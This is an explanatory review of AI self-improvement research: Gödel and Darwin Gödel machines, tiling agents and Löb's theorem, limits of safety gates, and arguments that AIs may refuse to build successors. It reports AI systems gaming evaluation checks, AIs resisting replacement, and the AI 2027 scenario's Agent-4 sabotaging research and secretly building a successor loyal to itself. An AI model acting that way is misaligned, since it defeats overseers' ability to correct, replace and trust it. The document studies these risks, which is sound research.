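The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly named after the Gödel machine, a much stricter design that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* in 2003. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a utility function and a set of axioms (statements it takes as given) about its hardware, its own code and its environment. Its proof searcher works through possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular rewrite would increase expected utility, and the machine then makes that change.

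Schmidhuber's machine edits itself in place. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that his analysis assumes the machine has a single life and cannot repeat a trial. It therefore needs to be certain before it acts. The coding agents can act on much weaker evidence because a failed child does little harm and the parent is still there.

Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice. Whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent, for example, depends on how the language model responds to it. An agent that had to prove things about its own future proofs would also be constrained by Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness.

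Even a working proof would protect only what the utility function values. If that function rewarded fast vaccine research and ignored the safety of volunteers, the machine could prove that removing its caution was an improvement. Schmidhuber's overview of the history of AI, *2006* (2007), notes that an optimal rewrite may destroy the proof searcher, so the machine might not keep requiring proofs either.

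### What later systems changed

Wang and colleagues built a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, to address a weakness in how the earlier system chose parents. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, an agent's own score had a correlation of only 0.285 with the best score its descendants would reach. Their new measure, which pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, had a correlation of 0.778. They prove that a perfect version of this measure would let the system make the same choices as a Gödel machine, provided that trials are repeatable and only the final agent matters.

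Their system started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks and reached 56.7%, using less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which reached 53.3% with the same language models. In a longer run on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. These correlations concern programming skill, but they suggest a problem for an original that tests only its immediate copy, because a copy that does well may still build poor successors.

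In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that proposes improvements, and the agents could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved this procedure into the program that agents can edit. Its agents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot set. Their accuracy at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers rose from 0 to 71%, although the zero was partly due to answers in the wrong format. Their score at designing a reward function for a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

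The improved procedure also helped on a different task. The researchers moved agents from the paper and robotics tasks to grading solutions to mathematics problems, where they first scored 0. Within 50 rounds, these agents produced graders that were 63% accurate, while the original procedure typically produced none that scored above 0.

The agents sometimes corrected their own mistakes. One version accepted 99% of research papers and was right only 49% of the time. The system detected the imbalance, and accuracy later rose to 63%. There was an incentive to fix this bias because it lowered the system's score, whereas losing a restraint that held the score down would have raised it.

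In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The results fell between those of random choice and the human-written rule, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers never let agents change the evaluation. An agent that could might raise its score without improving, like the hedonistic chess player that gives itself a utility function of 1.

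*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes agents that plan an edit by comparing their attempts at several tasks, or by studying how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports scores of 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. It used a newer language model than the earlier systems, so better editing does not explain all of the difference in scores. The same paper mentions AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. This should make the score harder to game, but it cannot protect a trait that the hidden evaluation does not measure.

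Some agents do edit themselves in place. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which patches its own code, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while running.

Other systems alter the language model itself. In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues found that every Absolute Zero model they tested had become less safe, even though the training material contained nothing openly harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

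### From coding agents to social drives

Absolute Zero is the closest of these systems to a brain-like AGI whose learned values change with experience. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less similar because it changes only the tools and routines around its language model. But the AFlow result shows that a new routine alone can weaken a restraint. The research AGI could leave a copy's sympathy untouched and have it draft three plans for each vaccine trial, then always adopt the fastest. The copy would still care about the volunteers, but its concern would have less effect on what happened to them.

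An edit to a copy's reward function would be much harder to judge than a new tool, because the tool helps or fails on the next task, while the copy's sympathy would fade slowly. Programming tasks also come with automatic tests, and there is no comparable test for sympathy.

The coding experiments provide little evidence about goal preservation, because people wrote the rule that decides which copies to build on, and no agent asks whether a child shares its goals. The research AGI would choose its own copies, and if it valued sympathy, it could include sympathy in the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest including safety in their system's score. However, once a check affects the score, selection also favours copies that defeat the check, as one copy did with the check for fabricated results.

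If the original never thought to test its copies for sympathy, later copies could lose it by accident. If it selected copies by how quickly they advanced the vaccine, kinder copies would score worse because they paused longer for safety. Goal preservation would not prevent this, because an agent can resist only the changes it notices. An AGI that edited itself in place and kept whatever sped up its work could drift in the same way, but making thousands of copies would give it far more variants to select from. The original could still discover the loss in its copies if it compared itself with the latest one, as well as comparing that copy with its parent.

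## Agents that must prove their successor safe

The coding agents kept any change that scored well, without having to show that it was safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents at the opposite extreme, which act only after proving that the action serves their goal. The paper is about "tiling" agents, which approve building agents much like themselves, with similar goals, which approve others in turn, as one tile repeats across a floor.

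The most straightforward design does not tile, meaning that an agent that demands proof of safety cannot approve even a successor that has the same goal and reasons in the same way.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, which is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference. T must be at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard example of such a system for whole numbers. The agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action will achieve its goal, G, and otherwise does nothing.

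Building a successor is an action, so it too needs a proof. If the original could work out and check everything the successor will ever do, the successor would hardly be smarter than the original. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the original to rely on general facts about how the successor chooses, which they call the Vingean principle.

If the successor follows the same rule in the same system, the general argument looks easy:

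1. The successor's code lets it take an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action achieves G.
2. So for anything the successor does, such a proof exists.
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So everything the successor does achieves G, and building it is safe.

The original has to prove the third step inside T, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that it can't, even though most people would accept the step without thinking about it.

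### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "there is a proof of the statement φ in T", and T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

If a system can prove that φ is true if φ is provable in that system, then it can prove φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is a contradiction. In that case, if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves a contradiction.

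The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which T can prove equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ", written L ↔ (□L → φ).

1. T can reason about its own proofs. It can therefore prove that a proof of L would yield a proof of □L → φ.
2. T can also prove that if L has a proof, then □L has one, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
3. Together these give □L → □φ.
4. Now suppose that T also proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □L → φ.
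5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
6. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L, and step 4 then gives φ.

This argument works for any statement φ, so a system that included "if I can prove it, it is true" for every statement would prove every statement, including the false ones.

Suppose φ is the research AGI's statement "giving the volunteers ten times the planned dose will achieve G". To trust its successor's proofs in general, the original would have to prove □φ → φ for this and every other such statement. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only if it can already prove φ. It would therefore have to settle in advance every action the successor might take, which the Vingean principle rules out. Even if the successor is safe, the original cannot prove it this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

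### Each generation a little weaker

The simplest workaround is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same about T₁, and so on. An original that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, because the third step of the argument is now one of T₁₀'s axioms. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₈.

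After ten generations the line reaches T₀ and stops. Starting at a higher level only delays this. Logicians can define systems at infinite levels, above every numbered one, but any descent from an infinite level still reaches the bottom in a finite number of steps.

The successors also lose some mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player always wins, whatever order they cut in. PA can prove this for any particular height of tree, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove it for all heights because it assumes that PA's separate proofs are all correct. So a chain of successors built this way would get worse at reasoning with each generation, although the purpose of building them was to get better ones.

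### A program that is offered chocolate

A forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, reduces all this to a program X that must answer one of two questions. Either someone offers it chocolate, or someone shows it the source code of another program, Y, and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on without end. For simplicity, the post assumes that X can always find out whether PA proves a given statement.

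Saying yes to chocolate can stand for any trait that designers want to last, such as sympathy. All the programs in the table say yes and differ only in which successors they accept. The last column assumes that PA's theorems are true.

| X accepts Y if | Does X accept itself? | Does X win? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (never) | No | Yes |
| Y has exactly the same code as X | Yes | Yes |
| PA proves that Y wins | No | Yes |
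| PA proves that if X wins, Y wins | Yes | No |
| PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | Yes |
| PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts | Yes | Yes |

The program that requires a proof that Y wins runs into the Löbian obstacle. To accept itself, it would need a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that every program PA proves to be a winner does win.

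Relaxing the requirement to a proof that "X wins implies Y wins" makes X accept every program Y, including those that refuse chocolate. By the definition of winning, if X accepts Y, then X can win only if Y does. PA can therefore prove that if "X wins implies Y wins" has a proof, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that PA proves "X wins implies Y wins" for any Y.

Counting the steps to a loss fixes the rule. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X cannot lose in one step, so nothing it accepts can either. Therefore X cannot lose in two steps, and neither can anything it accepts. The same argument extends to every number of steps. The circular proof no longer works, because if X accepts Y and X is safe for n steps, it follows only that Y is safe for n − 1 steps.

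X has to prove only that Y is no worse than X, not that X wins. A person who trusts PA does the rest of the reasoning from outside. The rule in the last row, suggested by a reader, works in a similar way, but X would reject a cleverer successor because it might recognise good programs that X could not.

### Partial ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which successors do not keep getting weaker. One uses an infinite series of systems, each with axioms saying that the next system's proofs are true. The simplest version is contradictory, because each system can translate its own proofs into the next system and so prove that its own proofs are true. They prevent this translation by attaching a condition to each axiom. The condition is true of every number, but a system can only verify it for particular numbers and cannot prove it for all of them. In their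 example, the condition is that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. The series then works, but its systems also prove that ZF is contradictory, which would be an odd belief for a trustworthy AI.

The other construction, called parametric polymorphism, adds an unknown whole number k. If k is above zero, the agent may rely on its successor's proofs, but with k reduced by one. If the successor proves that something is safe for k steps, the agent can conclude that it is safe for k − 1. An outside observer can see that k could be arbitrarily large, so the chain of successors could be arbitrarily long. It is unclear what k would mean to an agent that had to act on it.

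*Working through a small tiling result* returns to the chocolate problem and tries to prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. The post says that the idea is not new and is likely to be brittle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) considers how language models might improve themselves, and accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period instead of exact proof.

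### Agents that go by expected utility

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it does not hold for reasoning with probabilities, though he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

Trust can be defined between "agent-moments", where an agent-moment is an agent at the time of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier moments trust its later ones with respect to every available modification that could violate those properties.

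Many ordinary decision rules fail this test. Demski and colleagues show why with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being someone who pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of zero. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses you $10. An agent that decides using its latest information would then refuse, so its earlier self has a reason to modify it.

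Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Such an agent pays the $10. It doesn't need to bind its later self, because that self already acts as the earlier one would have wanted.

In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. The tiling proof is short. For any policy in which the agent edits itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the edit. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies score the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice, which leaves no later decisions for it to trust.

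UDT 1.0 is more realistic, because the agent chooses each response separately without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. It can therefore fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. An agent with this problem would have a reason to edit itself, so the theorem has to assume the problem away. It needs five assumptions:

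| Assumption | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-grained fairness | Making an edit is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and later acting as the edit would have dictated. |
| Limited self-modification | An edit changes the response to one other observation and cannot force further edits. |
| Faith in joint argmax | Before the agent knows what its best later choice will be, it values that choice at least as highly as the best option available. |
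| Action coordination | The later action that looks best by itself is also best in combination with the best earlier action. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent knows that it will choose its later actions by the same rule. |

Under these conditions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. An edit can only commit the agent to a later response, and the agent expects its later self to choose one at least as good. This satisfies the Vingean principle, since the agent knows how its later self will make the choice without knowing which response it will choose.

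Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and acknowledge the weak points. The limit on edits is severe. They compare the faith assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also needs the agent to hold probabilities about its own probabilities, and the known way to do that without contradiction is computationally infeasible.

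A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the faith assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, an edit can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε, so the proof does not amplify the error. With repeated learning, the average error shrinks to zero, given further assumptions about how the agent learns and how the values of its actions fit together. The agent can still make individual mistakes, however, and one early edit that removed sympathy could matter more than thousands of later good decisions.

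### Trusting an exact copy

Demski and colleagues define trust between agent-moments, which need not belong to the same agent. So whether the research AGI can trust a copy that starts running tomorrow is the same logical question as whether it can trust itself tomorrow. If it cannot prove that its own future reasoning is sound, moving that reasoning to another computer will not help. An AGI willing to keep running without such a proof has little reason to reject an exact copy for lack of one.

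The chocolate program that accepts only its own code relies on this. It needs no soundness theorem, but it would reject a successor that differed by even one character, so it could never improve.

Two copies can even use Löb's theorem to cooperate. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that plays a game in which each side can read the other's code before choosing to cooperate or betray the other. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots play, each one's choice therefore depends on what it can prove about the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. PA can therefore prove □φ → φ, where φ is "both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof of φ, so both cooperate. Researchers have checked this kind of argument by computer.

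That result covers one known choice in a game with fixed rules. An agent that builds a successor would need assurance about decisions that neither can yet foresee.

An agent can also test an altered copy of itself instead of proving anything about it, but it cannot test its own future self. Demski and colleagues suspect that even realistic tiling theorems will have to restrict self-modification, partly because a learning agent can never finish observing the effects of a permanent change. Tests on a copy must also end before all of those effects can be observed.

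### Small risks over many generations

Testing leaves some risk at every step, and the risks add up. Suppose each generation of successors has a 0.3% chance of introducing a bad change, which is about the most that 1,000 clean, independent trials can rule out. If p is the risk per generation, the chance of at least one bad change in n generations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each generation independently has a 0.3% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 26% after 100 generations and 95% after 1,000. Keeping the total risk of a billion changes near 1% would require each change to have only about a 1 in 100 billion chance of being unsafe. To establish that by testing alone, the original agent would need about 300 billion trials without a failure for every change.

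The original agent can undo a bad change by going back to an earlier generation, as long as it still exists, still controls its line of successors, and notices that the change was bad.

The total risk can also stay small if each change is safer than the one before. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks how quickly the risks must shrink for a system that goes on changing forever. These figures show how much the rate matters:

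| Risk of the nth change | Chance of a bad change in the first 1,000 | In the first billion | If the changes never stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% every time | 95% | practically certain | certain |
| 0.3% divided by n | 2.2% | 6.2% | certain |
| 0.3% divided by n² | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Lowering the risk this fast requires ever stricter tests, which reject good changes along with bad ones. Scrivens calculates this loss for gates that classify changes by their visible features, when safe and unsafe changes look partly alike. In one example, the gate's rates of accepting unsafe changes may add up to no more than 1 over a million steps. The best possible gate of this kind would let through about 87 safe improvements. A gate that relied on a mathematical guarantee and accepted half of the safe changes would let through about 500,000.

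This limit would probably apply to watching a copy behave, since that means judging the copy by visible features. The limit is weaker for some schedules in which risk falls very slowly. Under those schedules, an ideal gate could in principle keep total risk bounded and continue to allow improvements, though improvements would still be rare over any realistic number of steps. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), tested 18 versions of such a gate and found that none met both requirements.

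Scrivens's method starts with a model already known to be safe, calculates how far its parameters can move before its behaviour could become unsafe, and accepts any change within that distance. This guarantee is narrower than a proof about everything a successor might do. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a check of this sort accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided the estimates behind the calculation were right. An original could use this method to make small adjustments to a copy, but it would first need a precise definition of "safe", which nobody has for sympathy. A change meant to abolish sympathy would also be too large to qualify.

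*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on every automatic gate, whether it relies on tests or proofs. Someone could write a candidate that contains the gate's code, runs that code on itself, and then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong about this candidate whatever it decides. So no gate that always reaches a decision, even a randomized one, can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

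This is a worst case, and such a candidate might never reach a gate. But a modified copy could become one more easily than most, because it remembers how the original judges things.

A gate that accepts only proven improvements, like the one in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, avoids bad changes, but Moser and colleagues show that it must also reject infinitely many good ones. A gate can instead score only what a candidate does within a fixed time. If the gate itself takes longer than that, no candidate can finish running it within the limit.

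But a time limit also hides whatever happens after it. In an example Moser and colleagues construct, the first agent solves all its tasks, but too slowly for any to count. Each successor learns to solve one of those slow tasks quickly and loses the ability to solve another. With 20 tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to 10 over ten rounds, while the number of tasks the agent can solve at any speed falls from 20 to 10. No agent in the chain tries to deceive the gate. The research AGI could lose its care for volunteers in the same way if the benefits of that care appeared only after its tests ended. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional evaluations with a much longer limit. They also note that their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a human.

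### Could an emulated human make a billion changes safely?

People are not formal systems, and they predict themselves and each other fairly well without proofs. Two researchers argued on an online forum about whether this makes the Löbian obstacle unimportant. One had worked on the obstacle, and the other had experience in program verification, which involves proving properties of software.

The researcher who thought the obstacle mattered proposed a thought experiment in which a brain emulation of the other researcher wants to become superintelligent without losing its values. It tries to make billions of mostly small changes to itself and uses careful human reasoning to decide which are safe. He expected the emulation to end up with very different values or stop working, unless it realised that ordinary reasoning could not supply the confidence each change required and gave up on making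 a billion changes. Formal proof was the only way he knew to get enough confidence, but he said that a convincing case to the contrary would change his mind.

The sceptic answered that an AI could choose changes that were easy to check. It could divide all possible situations into a finite number of groups, describe how one might lead to another, and have a computer verify every path. Similar methods have worked well on complicated software. The AI could also require a safety proof for each proposed change. This would exclude some safe changes, but he did not think the loss was serious. In his experience, concrete examples were evidence against the obstacle. He agreed that he saw human reasoning as a sign that some safe method outside formal logic probably existed, but he did not think the emulation was the best way to describe their disagreement.

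His opponent replied that work on the obstacle had begun with the demand for proofs. A person believes that the first AI is safe because it accepts only changes that it has proved safe, and because what it proves is true. The AI needs the same argument about its successor, but by Löb's theorem it can't establish that what the successor proves is true. Checking every path also requires knowing the design. Nobody today could check the millionth AI in a chain, because the 999,999th would build it on principles that people might not understand. The only available argument is that each AI in the chain builds only safe successors.

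Other readers were divided. One observed that an AI that misjudges a change to its own way of deciding may get every later decision wrong, whereas a person who misjudges a situation usually gets only that situation wrong. Another thought the problem came from assuming the AI would use formal logic, when it could run its successor in a simulation and see what happened.

The compounding figures support the first researcher's view that an agent needs high confidence in each change. An emulation that judged 999,999 of every million changes correctly would still make about a thousand bad changes in a billion. The figures do not show that proofs could achieve an error rate of 1 in 100 billion, since a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions about the hardware and about what counts as safe. The sceptic's methods look strongest where changes are few and their effects are limited. An original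 that wants to remove one drive from one copy needs to be right only once, so it could rely on ordinary evidence even if that evidence would be too weak for a billion changes.

### Removing a drive on purpose

Tiling theory is about when an agent that wants to keep its goals can trust what it builds. Removing sympathy deliberately changes an agent's goals, at least if the agent cares about people for their own sake.

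In the proof-based design, the answer depends on what G requires. If G requires only a working vaccine, the rule allows a successor without sympathy, as long as the original can prove that building it will lead to the vaccine. If G also requires that the volunteers come to no harm, the original has a harder task than before. The successor has another goal, so the original can no longer argue that the successor acts only on proofs of G. The original would have to confine the successor tightly enough, or make it simple enough, to check everything it might do. The Löbian obstacle therefore gives an agent no special reason to prefer a successor with different goals.

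An agent that found no way around the obstacle would never build anything it could not fully predict, and so would keep its social drives. Its designers might find it useless and relax the requirement to prove its successor safe, which would remove the protection along with the obstacle.

The theorem about UDT 1.0 also assumes that the agent judges every option by a single utility function. If that function includes concern for volunteers, the agent will not rate an edit that makes it ignore them above leaving its later self alone. But the research AGI would not meet the theorem's assumptions. Its learned values change with experience, so it cannot know that it will choose by the same standard next year. Its drives also conflict. When it is thinking about patients waiting for a vaccine, it may want to stop its later self from pausing a trial, much as the agent with the two buttons has reason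 to override its other choice. The fairness assumption also fails if people can see the AGI's values and treat it differently because of them, as in the bargaining cases of Miller and colleagues.

If an assumption fails, the proof gives no reason to think the AGI wouldn't edit itself or build a callous copy, but it doesn't show that the AGI would. Even if every assumption holds, the proof shows only that the AGI doesn't strictly prefer an edit. It may be indifferent, and could then drop a drive that doesn't affect its expected utility.

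A successor could easily lose sympathy in Byrnes's sense, which is a reward and not a goal about the world. The original agent might build a successor that protects volunteers because it calculates that it should, but has no built-in pleasure in their recovery. If the successor protected them as well as the original did, a tiling proof would still show that the goal was preserved.

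## An AI that declines to build a more capable successor

An AI with no interest in formal proof might still refuse to build a more capable successor because the successor could destroy it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) takes the usual reasons for thinking that advanced AI threatens people and applies them to an AI deciding whether to make a better one. He agrees that greater capability is useful, but argues that it benefits whichever agent ends up with it, and that agent may have other goals. The more common view, found in *If Anyone Builds It*, is that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

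Before an AI can safely build something more capable than itself, it has to solve the problem of building successors aligned to itself, which elifland and niplav define in *Successor alignment*. Salib thinks AIs will find this about as hard as people do.

### The steel collector and the rival clip-maker

The argument rests on three premises. A highly capable agent could have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it will usually find it useful to survive, gain power and gather resources. And it is hard to give a capable agent exactly the goal its maker intends. All three apply whether the maker is a person or an AI.

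In Salib's first example, an AI that maximises paper clips builds a stronger AI and tells it to collect the world's steel. The steel AI starts to take apart the computers the paper-clip AI runs on. When the paper-clip AI tries to disable it, the steel AI destroys the paper-clip AI, because it couldn't collect more steel if it were disabled.

The maker could try giving its own goal to the successor. People cannot write down everything they value, but an AI might be able to find its objective function, the code that scored its behaviour during training, and copy it into the successor. Salib points out that this can produce a rival, because if the function counts "clips that I make", "I" refers to the maker in the original and to the successor in the copy.

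Suppose there are 100 kilograms of steel. The original makes one clip from each kilogram, and its successor makes two.

| What the goal counts | Original keeps the steel | Successor takes the steel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All clips, whoever makes them | 100 | 200 |
| Clips that the original makes | 100 | 0 |
| Clips that the successor makes | 0 | 200 |

An AI that valued all paperclips would give its steel to a more capable successor, but one that valued only the paperclips it made itself would lose everything by doing so, even if the successor had a word-for-word copy of its goal. Salib expects training to usually produce the second kind of goal, because a learner rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little about making them.

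Such a goal can also make editing in place look better than building a successor. If the original doubled its own output and still counted the improved machine as itself, it would score 200.

### Sharing one goal, and retraining

To avoid the rivalry, the maker could connect both agents to one objective function with a single running total. Salib argues that this also fails, because an AI may not care about its objective function. He relies on "goal misgeneralization", in which an agent learns to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training.

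In an experiment he cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training environment always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the AI earn more rewards. When researchers moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless.

A paper-clip AI trained on bent wire might similarly come to value bending metal. Suppose it trains a successor with the same reward function, and the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient. Casting earns high rewards, so the successor comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement as measured by the reward function, but by the original's learned values it wastes metal that should be bent, and each agent has a reason to take the metal from the other.

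Salib gives three reasons to expect capable learners to develop goals other than reward itself. Many different goals earn the same reward in training, and the learner tends to build on whichever one succeeds first. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around, just as people find it easier to plan their day around food than around their number of descendants. Finally, developers discard AIs that they catch tampering with the reward signal, so training selects against agents that pursue the signal directly.

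Copying the objective function does not copy the learned goals, as with the reward function in Byrnes's account. Salib thinks an AI could give its learned goals to a newly trained successor only if it could first interpret them, which nobody can yet do.

An AI that retrains itself on new data does not create a second agent, but the retrained AI may have different goals, such as caring about casting where the earlier one cared about bending. A reader suggested making such changes gradually and keeping backups. Salib, posting online as petersalib, replied that the changed AI would not want to restore the backup. He allowed that an AI might predict a change of goals just before it happened and stop, but doubted that it could do so without being able to interpret its own mind.

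The argument is weaker for exact copies, which have the same learned goals even if nobody understands those goals. Salib replies that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often act in ways that diverge from their members' goals, and that copies would still become rivals if their goals referred to themselves, as in "metal that I bend". He considers faster hardware a fairly low-risk improvement, but a human brain emulation running at very high speed would experience the physical world as extremely slow, which might change its priorities.

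### An economic model of the same refusal

The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had already reached a similar conclusion with a model of a "jungle" economy, in which any agent can take everything that weaker agents own. His AI starts with no power but can spend resources to gain some. If it reaches power level y, its net gain is:

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

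Here f(s) is what a person of strength s owns, and c(y) is the cost of reaching level y. If each increase in power brings in more than it costs, the AI keeps increasing its power until it owns everything.

Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by building specialist AIs with narrower goals, and gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. A maker loses control of a specialist if their goals differ, the specialist wants more than it could take from agents no stronger than the maker, and the specialist is stronger than the maker. A power specialist would meet all three conditions. The paper-clip AI leaves the power specialist off because switching it on would result in no clips instead of some. It would still build research specialists, because they do not gain power themselves and would refuse to build a power specialist for the same reason as the paper-clip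 AI.

The paper-clip AI might try giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seized, but Gans doubts that this would work. The specialist could never be certain that it had finished its job or had enough power, and being switched off is irreversible. It would therefore keep gathering power, using resources that its maker wanted for clips.

The result depends heavily on whether the AI builds a successor or edits itself. Gans acknowledges that an AI that could improve itself while committing itself to its original goals would not have to create a rival, and could again end up taking everything. His model therefore gives an AI a reason to avoid building power-seeking successors, but no reason to avoid editing itself if it can do so reliably.

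### Which ability comes first

Salib thinks Gans assumed too much by ruling out other kinds of self-improvement and by supposing that an AI could never align its successor. He instead asks when an AI would gain each of three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning the result with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people |
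| --- | --- | --- |
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

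He considers the third row by far the most likely, because he thinks it lists the abilities from easiest to hardest. To see the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable agent might have different ones. To improve itself, it must also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because most ways of building a capable AI give it the wrong goals.

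Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did. He also finds the rows marked "high" somewhat reassuring, because if alignment were easy enough to be solved early, people would probably solve it soon too. That reasoning fails if aligning a successor is easier for an AI than for a person.

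The prediction also assumes that an AI that can recognize the risk will act on it. Salib notes that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could readily explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one. But a model that can explain this might still help build the next model when someone asks.

### Whether an AI could align its own successor

Several readers of the paper thought an AI could begin with changes too small to threaten its goals. It might move to faster processors, or connect a calculator or a search engine directly to its mind. These changes would make it more capable, and it would learn about itself by making them. Eventually it might know enough to show that a deeper change was safe.

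Salib, writing as petersalib, agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but he expected them to bring smaller gains. He suggested limiting his argument to improvements that could plausibly cause unplanned changes in an AI's goals, which he thought would be as dangerous for an AI to make as for a person. He did not say why many safe steps could not add up to a large improvement.

The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a series in which each AI builds a slightly more capable successor that it can still trust. An AI of roughly human ability would then not have to align a superintelligence straight away. It might also find AI minds easier to interpret than humans do, if AI systems "think" in the same language. But each step would carry some risk, and those risks would accumulate over a long series.

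*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, imagines an AI that solves the problem in about a month. Agent-3, one of a series of AIs at one company, tries to make Agent-4 follow the company's rules and fails, partly because it cannot tell whether it has succeeded. Agent-4 has its own goals and recognises the danger that Salib describes. It holds back research that would lead to its replacement, and plans to build a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 while appearing loyal to the company.

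In the more pessimistic of the two endings to *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has 300,000 copies thinking at 60 times human speed, or about 1.5 million years of a researcher's work in a month. But its drives conflict, and it doesn't know which of its preferences are its real goals. It avoids most of the question by designing Agent-5 with a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. It then works out how its own circuits function and rewrites them in a cleaner form, which becomes Agent-5.

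In episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), an interview about the scenario, host Daniel Filan asked Lifland why Agent-4 would succeed where people had failed. Lifland answered mainly that Agent-4 could put at least 1,000 times as much thought into the problem as human researchers. He also suggested that passing on goals an AI already has might be easier than instilling different ones. For example, training might push every advanced AI towards wanting power, in which case Agent-4 would hardly have to do anything.

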